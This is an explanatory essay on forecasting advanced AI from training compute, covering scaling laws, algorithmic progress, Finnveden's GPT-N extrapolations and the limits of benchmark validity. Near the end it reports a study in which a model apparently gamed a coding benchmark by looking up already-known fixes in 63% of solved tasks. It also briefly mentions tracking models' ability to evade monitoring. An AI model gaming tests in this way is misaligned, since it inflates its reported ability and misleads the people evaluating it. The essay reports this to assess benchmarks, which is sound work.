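# Benchmark scores, algorithmic progress and compute-based forecasts of advanced AI

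## How a compute-based forecast works

A compute-based forecast of advanced AI uses the amount of computation that goes into training AI systems to predict when they will reach some high level of ability. Over the past decade, developers have trained successive models with far more computation, and the newer models have scored higher on tests. A forecaster who expects both trends to continue can calculate when the scores will pass a chosen level and give that year as the date of advanced AI. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, did this calculation for the successors of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year.

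### What the forecast aims at

Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, including AI research. Many forecasters predict the arrival of a related milestone instead, and their choice of milestone affects the date they predict.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. In one respect that is a lower bar than the one for advanced AI, since the median human is not a skilled engineer or physicist.

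Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined the term by the AI's effect and meant it to be less restrictive than AGI. A system that could read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. He also counted AI that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.

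Test scores are more direct evidence about AGI than about transformative AI, because they measure what a system can do, while the size of its effect also depends on what it costs and who uses it. A few very strong abilities might be enough to transform the economy, so transformative AI could arrive while a model's average score across many subjects is still mediocre.

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

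Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A fivefold increase is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

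A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text the model has not seen before, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of about 0.11. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 and 1.11 in these two cases.

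*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. Pachocki measured these losses on OpenAI's internal code. Loss depends on how predictable the text is, so another company's figures would not be comparable.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes one model from another. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks used in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated by about the time of GPT-4. This makes it difficult to extrapolate scores over many years, because the forecaster has to keep moving to harder tests, and a score of 90% on a new test is not equivalent to 90% on the old one.

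### The four steps

The inference from compute to a date runs as follows.

1. Training compute grows at a known rate.
2. More training compute lowers loss.
3. Lower loss raises benchmark scores.
4. High enough benchmark scores mean advanced AI.

Step 1 is the best measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Over that period, the trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. The estimate is consistent with spending data. Training costs rise about 3.5× a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5× as much chip performance as the year before, which together make a little over 5×.

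It is less certain whether this rate will last. Part of the growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and developers did nothing to compensate, growth would fall from 5× to roughly 3.6× a year. The leading laboratories' chip stocks have also been growing faster than the world's total, and Epoch AI points out that this cannot continue for long once those laboratories hold a large share of the total.

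Step 2 relies on scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's performance to the resources that went into it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It also stresses that scaling laws are observed regularities, not mathematical guarantees, and could break down at untried amounts of compute. Loss cannot fall to zero in any case, since no model could predict human text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible.

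The link in step 3 is weaker, at least for recent models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared loss with a single capability score that combines many benchmarks. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It can raise scores a great deal without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. Lower loss may still help when everything else is equal, but recent models have also differed in other ways.

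Step 4 is a judgement, and no curve supplies it. Somebody has to decide which benchmark matters and what score on it would indicate advanced AI. (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines took another route, estimating how large a neural network would have to be to match a human at a task.)

### An invented example

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the largest model has used 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 60% on a demanding benchmark. Suppose also that in earlier models each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.05, and each such drop added 10 points to the score. A forecaster decides that a score of 95% would mean advanced AI.

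The model is 35 points short. Closing that gap requires loss to fall by 0.175, which requires 3.5 more orders of magnitude of compute, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, this takes five years, so the forecast is the end of 2031.

The straight lines are a simplification. A score cannot exceed 100%, so a real curve has to flatten somewhere, and where it flattens can affect the answer considerably. But more careful forecasts have the same structure, with a distance to cover, in orders of magnitude, and a speed.

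### Effective compute

The example leaves out algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. It assumes that developers will still use the methods of 2026 in 2031, but in practice they find better ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data and training techniques as algorithmic progress. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-5, which does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

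Forecasters bring this into the calculation through effective compute:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

Here C(t) is the training compute of a leading model in year *t*, in FLOP. A(t) is algorithmic efficiency, which is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in a base year divided by the compute needed to reach it in year *t*. A is 1 in the base year, and if the same performance takes a third as much compute one year later, A rises to 3.

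If C grows 5× a year and A grows 3× from a base year of 2026, a 2027 model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It should perform about as well as a model built with 2026 methods and 15 times the 10²⁶ FLOP of the 2026 model. A can also include gains from reinforcement learning, provided that the forecaster measures performance by benchmark scores and not by loss. This avoids the problem with step 3, but the forecast then depends more on A, which is harder to measure than C.

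If both growth rates stay constant, the waiting time is a simple quotient:

years to wait = log₁₀(E needed ÷ E now) ÷ (log₁₀ g_C + log₁₀ g_A)

where g_C and g_A are the yearly growth factors of C and A. In the example the numerator is 3.5. The denominator rises from 0.70 to 1.18 when A triples every year, and the wait shrinks from five years to three.

Some writers apply the same idea to all the computing hardware in use rather than to single training runs. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5×), more investment (2.5×) and more efficient algorithms (3×) to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10× a year. They think the growth of compute is fairly easy to extrapolate, and that the hard part is predicting how compute turns into capabilities.

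Recent evidence suggests that C alone has become a poor guide to the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, suspects that the company's largest models used more. Outsiders can rarely check, since laboratories usually keep these numbers secret. Still, the most capable models of a given year need not be the ones with the most training compute, so a forecaster who plots only the largest runs could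 miss much of what is raising benchmark scores.

### Which way the errors run

There are two main doubts about the method. The first is that the last step may fail, because either high scores or advanced AI could arrive without the other. The second is that A(t) may grow faster or slower than the forecaster assumed. Bengio and colleagues cite growth of 2× to 6× a year, which over five years would multiply A by anywhere from 32 to nearly 7,800.

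The table applies both doubts to the invented example. In the last two rows, the forecaster has misjudged what a score of 95% means. In one, advanced AI needs two orders of magnitude more effective compute than reaching that score does, and in the other it needs one order of magnitude less.

| Assumption | Distance (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
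| No algorithmic progress | 3.5 | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| A grows 2× a year | 3.5 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| A grows 3× a year | 3.5 | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| A grows 6× a year | 3.5 | 1.48 | 2.4 |
| A grows 3× a year, 95% is too low a bar | 5.5 | 1.18 | 4.7 |
| A grows 3× a year, 95% is too high a bar | 2.5 | 1.18 | 2.1 |

Advanced AI comes sooner than the forecast date if algorithms improve faster than the forecaster assumed, and later if they improve more slowly. Leaving out A makes the forecast too late if there is any algorithmic progress.

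In the last step, forecasters are probably more likely to set the bar too low than too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. If a benchmark is easier than the work it stands for, the forecast date will be too early. The bar can also be too high, because researchers who build new benchmarks often choose the tasks current models do worst on. A model might do most skilled work well while still failing some of those tasks, so a forecast that requires it to pass them all would give too late a date.

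With growth of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, misjudging the bar by a factor of ten in the compute required moves the date by only about ten months. A more serious problem would arise if no score on the benchmark corresponded to advanced AI, for instance because the benchmark left out some ability that skilled work requires and that more compute does not bring. There would then be no distance to put into the formula, and the resulting date would be meaningless.

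The two kinds of error can also cancel. Suppose that A triples every year and advanced AI needs 5.5 orders of magnitude, so the true wait is 4.7 years. A forecaster who ignored algorithmic progress and set the requirement a hundred times too low would have predicted 5.0 years, which is nearly the right answer.

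## From training compute to benchmark scores

The middle steps of a compute-based forecast turn compute into loss, and loss into benchmark scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden's projection from GPT-3, shows in detail how he did this and what choices he made. Developers have since released models whose scores he could compare with his curves.

### Plotting scores against loss

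OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. The largest, GPT-3 itself, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Finnveden chose not to plot scores against parameters and extend the line, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than a small model can use efficiently, so the small models were unusually good for their size, while the largest had barely enough. A line through these points would be too flat and would underestimate how much a larger model gains when it also gets more data.

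Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead. This assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on benchmarks, whether they reached that loss through size or data. He was willing to assume this for models built and trained like GPT-3, and he expected deviations on individual tests to average out. The assumption does not cover models that are later trained in different ways.

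Raw scores are not comparable across tests, since guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and nothing on a translation. Finnveden therefore rescaled them:

normalised score = (score − chance) ÷ (maximum − chance)

A raw 70% on a four-option test becomes 60% when scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets 0% and a perfect score gets 100%. He often guessed the maximum score. Where he had a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it, and for translation he chose a figure "somewhat arbitrarily".

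He then sorted the tests into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight in the average. OpenAI had averaged over individual tests, and its curve bent sharply upwards at the end. Much of that bend came from arithmetic, because the largest models suddenly improved at it and it had ten tests, while the typical category had four or five. Finnveden's average rises much more evenly, but it gives SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests, the same weight as a single test of verbal analogies.

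### What a lower loss costs

To put a price on lower loss, Finnveden used a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had published in 2020:

L(N, D) = [(N_c ÷ N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c ÷ D]^α_D

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the other constants to their experiments: α_N is about 0.076, α_D about 0.103, N_c about 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c about 1.8 × 10¹³. The first term inside the bracket shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. Enlarging only the model or only the data soon stops helping, because the other term remains.

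Training takes about 6ND FLOP if the model sees each token once. For every token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The pair of N and D that reaches a given loss with the least compute is the one that minimises 6ND, and with these constants D should grow as N to the power 0.74. A model with a trillion parameters should then be trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reach a loss of about 1.45. Each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%.

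Kaplan and colleagues had also published a simpler law that predicts loss from compute alone. The two laws conflict above about a trillion parameters, where the simpler law predicts reaching a given loss with less compute than a single pass through the necessary data would take. Finnveden therefore used L(N, D), although it also has errors. GPT-3 took about six times as much compute as L(N, D) predicts for the loss GPT-3 reached. A different set of constants from the same paper would have made his final compute estimates two to five times larger, and he treated that range as the minimum uncertainty readers should assume.

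### Lines and sigmoids

Finnveden expected scores to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. A model starts at the level of guessing, improves quickly as it picks up useful rules of thumb, and then approaches the maximum slowly. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from noisy early points where such a curve will start to flatten. He therefore fitted both straight lines and sigmoids of the form

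s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x can be the logarithm of compute, x₀ is the point at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness.

The choice between a straight line and a sigmoid matters a great deal near the top of the scale. Suppose a model scores 50% and gains 10 points for each order of magnitude of compute. A straight line reaches 95% after another 4.5 orders of magnitude, while a sigmoid with the same slope at 50% takes 7.4. Data up to 50% would not favour either curve.

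Finnveden thought the lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%. He thought the sigmoids were the more sensible median guess but suspected they were somewhat pessimistic, because the observed trends still looked straight and a sigmoid has to start bending at 50%. He called this speculation and said it could go either way.

### The estimate and the models that followed

He concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. If developers simply kept enlarging the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not reach those scores within 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He then lowered this estimate by a factor of about ten to account for better software and possible data shortages.

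By the law above, a run with 100,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 40 trillion tokens. The Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over one trillion. Finnveden thought developers could find at least ten times as much in books, video and the rest of the web, though poorer data might make training up to ten times more expensive. But he also would not have been surprised if new methods made training ten to a hundred times more efficient within five years.

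PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, provided the first check. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, added it to his earlier graph without refitting the curves. Google had not published a comparable loss, so he inferred one from the model's size and data. PaLM's average score fell on the trend, though it did better than expected on SuperGLUE and worse on question answering and passage completion. Finnveden noted that this was arguably a little disappointing, because Google's researchers had two more years of methods to draw on and said they had improved on earlier ones.

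By then the law underneath the graph was in doubt. DeepMind researchers had trained a model called Chinchilla and fitted a new law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the rest is the reducible loss. In practice, the Chinchilla and Kaplan laws differ mainly in how they balance model size and data. Under the Chinchilla law, data should grow in proportion to parameters, so a trillion-parameter model should get about 21 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as the Kaplan law recommends. Models trained in Kaplan's way do follow Kaplan's curve, but they waste compute.

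The same compute now achieves a lower loss, so extrapolations of benchmark scores predict faster progress. Cotra's biological anchors moved the other way, by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, because that method fixes the number of parameters first and then adds the compute needed to train on the extra data. It was hard to say how much faster the benchmark extrapolation should be. One commenter overlaid the two sets of curves and read off a hundredfold reduction in compute. Finnveden objected that the overlay ignored the larger data requirement he had already included, and that the two losses were not in the same units. Loss depends on both the text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

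In 2023 Finnveden redrew the graph with the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicted faster progress even before he added any new models. He then added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 tests. GPT-4 beat the projection on grade-school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell short on pronoun resolution and on reading with arithmetic. The average was again on the trend, though he had expected slightly better, as before, because methods had improved since GPT-3.

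The table compares these models with his 2020 estimate. The compute figures for PaLM and GPT-3 come from the 6ND formula, the PaLM-2 figure uses leaked numbers, and the GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| PaLM-2 (2023) | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
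| Near-maximum scores, earliest | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| Near-maximum scores, adjusted for software and data | 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁸ | 4 to 5 |
| Near-maximum scores, 2020 methods | 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 5 to 6 |

Pachocki of OpenAI says these benchmarks were largely saturated by about GPT-4. If he is right, saturation took about 64 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden's most optimistic figure was 1,000 times and his adjusted estimate was 10,000 to 100,000 times, so he predicted saturation much too late.

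But a benchmark can stop being useful well before models reach its maximum score. In the 2023 discussion, Finnveden read his new graph as showing that an average of 90% would take about one order of magnitude more training compute, and 95% about three. If he was counting from GPT-4, models would reach 95% near 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is inside his adjusted range from 2020. So part of the apparent miss comes from different definitions of saturation, but it is hard to say how much without the missing GPT-4 scores.

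MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Finnveden's 2020 graphs did not include, shows the same pattern with better data. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%. On Finnveden's normalised scale, GPT-3 had covered 28% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, and GPT-4 had covered 90%. Most of the climb took 1.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years after GPT-4, so the last few points took about as long as much of the climb had. Companies then stopped reporting the test.

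### How large the errors are

Two or three new models are too few to test a method well. A back-test makes more use of existing data. The forecaster hides the strongest models, fits a curve to the weaker ones and compares the prediction with the hidden scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this for 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Its procedure was close to Finnveden's. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then fitted a sigmoid relating loss to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks.

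For aggregate scores, predictions one order of magnitude ahead were wrong by 6 percentage points on average. On a curve that gains 10 points per order of magnitude, that equals an error of 0.6 orders of magnitude in the compute required, which is tolerable for most purposes. But the error grew for predictions further ahead, and Finnveden was extrapolating over five or six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also could not predict far ahead when only weak models were available and the curve had not yet begun to climb.

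Single tasks were less predictable. Over half had prediction errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger ones, and multiple-choice tasks were among the worst. A plausible reason is that whether a model picks the right option depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer a 30% probability. If three wrong answers share the rest equally, it chooses correctly, but if one of them gets 40%, it chooses wrongly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Researchers who tracked these probabilities across many model families found that the share going to wrong options fluctuates as compute grows.

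Some tasks remain harder to predict than others even when developers control the whole experiment. In one set of tests, researchers used small models to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model on eight tasks. The predictions were within 2 points on four tasks. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores also fluctuated between neighbouring snapshots of the same training run. Those fluctuations limit how precisely any curve can predict the scores.

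It is unclear whether forecasters should predict loss from compute and then scores from loss. Each stage adds error, and a small error in predicted loss can become a larger error in predicted scores. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained with a consistent set of recipes, fitting accuracy directly to compute extrapolated better than the two-stage method. Compute alone predicts scores less well across companies that use different recipes.

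Observational scaling laws address this last problem without training any models. Researchers collected the published scores of about 100 models and found that a few underlying numbers account for most of the variation across benchmarks. In the simplest case there is one such number, S, and each family of models follows

S = a + b × log C

where C is training compute and a and b differ by family. A sigmoid then converts S into the score on a particular test. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into S, but a given S implies roughly the same scores whoever built the model. With this method the researchers could predict, from weaker models, some abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly.

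Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods and back-tested them on 38 models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either the main component from observational scaling laws or a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers. According to Apollo Research, their actual forecasts used release date to predict the preference rating and that rating to predict the score, without using compute. Release dates have the advantage of being publicly known. But they also reflect algorithmic progress, spending and everything else that changes with time, so forecasts based on them are good only while all of those continue as before. Such forecasts can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed.

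### Sudden jumps and curves with breaks

Two of GPT-3's categories, arithmetic and word scrambling (putting a jumbled word's letters back in order), showed a different pattern from the others. Scores did not improve with size among the smaller models, then rose very fast among the larger ones. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted scores of roughly zero for the larger ones.

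Finnveden's explanation was that these tasks are narrow, so a model that has learned the trick can apply it to nearly every question. All-or-nothing scoring may also contribute. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and every digit must be correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time succeeds on 3% of sums (0.5⁵), while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time succeeds on 59%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score, which helps explain why abrupt changes can become more predictable when researchers plot a smoother measure of ability.

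How much this matters depends on what advanced AI consists of. If it requires many separate skills, jumps in each will come at different times and overall performance will rise fairly smoothly, as the averages on Finnveden's graphs did. If it depends on one narrow ability, such as noticing and correcting one's own mistakes over a long task, the average could give little warning. Finnveden leaned towards the first view. He took GPT-3's steady average as some evidence that scaling alone would not bring big surprises, but he did not rule out surprises from new algorithms.

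In 2023 a critic told him that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural networks' performance accurately, and recommended a broken neural scaling law. This is a power law whose slope can change. With one break it has the form

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is an error rate and x is compute. Well below d, the error above its floor a falls as x to the power −c₀. Well above d, it falls as x to the power −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f controls how gradual the change is. Such a curve can stay flat and then drop steeply, as arithmetic errors did, and further breaks allow further changes of pace.

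Finnveden replied that his data points were too noisy for this. The formula has six free constants with a single break, and GPT-3 supplied eight points per test. Epoch AI favoured simple curves in its back-test for the same reason. Finnveden did take a useful point from the suggestion, that the speed at which models rise from the level of guessing may be little help in predicting how they approach the maximum. A forecaster might then do better to fit only the points above about 50%. That would leave still fewer points, and it would not help with a break that lies beyond the largest model so far. A more flexible curve could describe such a break only once it had begun, because earlier data contain no information about it.

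### Training after pretraining, and computing at answer time

All these methods assume that compute, loss and scores describe one process. That was nearly true for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text and then tested with a few examples in the prompt. Developers now follow training on text prediction, called pretraining, with a long stage of reinforcement learning, and they let the model do much more computation before it answers.

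Reinforcement learning breaks the connection between loss and benchmark scores because developers measure loss before this stage begins. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses but very different scores. IT之家 reports that Kaplan found a similar pattern among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on his combined measure, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

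Computation at answer time has a similar effect. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately. A model may be almost unable to predict the answer to a hard problem this way, yet reach it easily after writing a thousand tokens of working. Models that write out this working, called a chain of thought, score far higher, though Pachocki acknowledges that it does not lower their perplexity. A developer can also run the model several times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and a program can check the result, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10% and n = 20, that is 88%. A benchmark score is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation used to obtain it, and two scores from the same model can differ more than scores from two generations of models.

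In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with the larger GPT-4.5. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. A forecaster who projected scores from loss in 2023 would have predicted a plateau and been badly wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

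GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, partly for economic reasons. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of their predecessor, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. An Epoch AI analyst estimated that a run of that size would have used at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve performance.

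Loss probably still matters. OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has dropped steeply during 2026. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems that the company had been posing for more than a year. The newer models may also have had better reinforcement learning, so lower loss may not be the only cause. But the pattern is consistent with a better pretrained model and more training afterwards both raising scores. A curve fitted to a period when only one of them was improving will give the wrong date once the other starts to improve.

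### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki published these figures in November 2026 to support a proposal that developers treat perplexity on a fixed body of text as a shared measure of general intelligence. They would also agree on perplexity limits not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. His reasons for choosing perplexity also support using it in forecasts. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, whereas researchers have tracked perplexity since before GPT-2, and it has kept falling as models became more capable.

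Jared Kaplan, whose scaling law Finnveden had used, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he objects to basing a limit on loss. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Developers could also change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. And a cap on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. He would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding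 up AI research.

The two men disagree less about forecasting than about regulation. Pachocki himself lists among his measure's weaknesses that it neglects later training. Kaplan's point about gaming matters to forecasters mainly for future data. The historical series is informative because laboratories have so far had every reason to minimise their loss. If an agreement penalised low loss, later points on the curve would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

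Comparisons between companies are a more immediate problem, as Finnveden had found with the Kaplan and Chinchilla losses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI raised this objection to Pachocki's proposal. The problem may even affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A concern reported by thezvi is that the published graph does not correct for this change. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi himself doubts, though he notes that OpenAI used a small amount of text for the test.

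The unknown floor makes extrapolation even harder. Suppose the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the lowest achievable loss on that text is 0.50, the model has removed 13% of the reducible loss. If the floor is 0.65, it has removed 27% and has much less left to remove. Under the Chinchilla law, these two improvements would require very different amounts of compute. Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to appear slower as models approach the floor, with each small improvement bringing a larger gain in intelligence.

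He also expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He says it was also unclear beforehand that fluent conversation would arrive at about GPT-3.5's loss and productive chain-of-thought reasoning at about GPT-4's. Loss may well be the smoothest trend available for forecasting, but predicting a date for advanced AI requires knowing the relevant threshold in advance, and these two became known only after someone had trained the models and tried them out.

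## Why a high score can mislead about general ability

The last step of a compute-based forecast is to take a high enough score as a sign of advanced AI. That is reasonable only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning it measures what people say it measures. Nobody can observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so researchers choose tasks that should require it and score the answers. The score may therefore overstate or understate how well a model reasons.

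Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and they use two checks to address it. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to AI benchmarks. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on the others, the benchmarks probably measure a shared ability. If the same models do equally well on a law exam, that ability may be much broader than mathematics.

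Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how their creators had dealt with validity. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Then 29 experts excluded some of these and answered a fixed set of questions about the rest. About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were controversial. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

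Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter included items because they were easy to obtain. Choosing items for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME is a mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

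A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, so these percentages do not measure how many benchmarks are invalid. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Scores that overstate ability

A model can sometimes reach the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features of the text can predict the answers to benchmark questions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Models that use tools have other shortcuts. SWE-bench Pro consists of real bugs in public software that programmers have already fixed, so the solution is often in the project's history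 or on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an automated auditor to review models' attempts and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. Its score dropped sharply once Jain's team closed off the project history and restricted internet access. Cursor, which published the study, sells its own coding agent. A model's success in looking up fixes is little evidence that it can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, though looking up a fix is a sensible thing for a programmer to do.

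Test items can also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which developers release without the later stages of training. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo from the original. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

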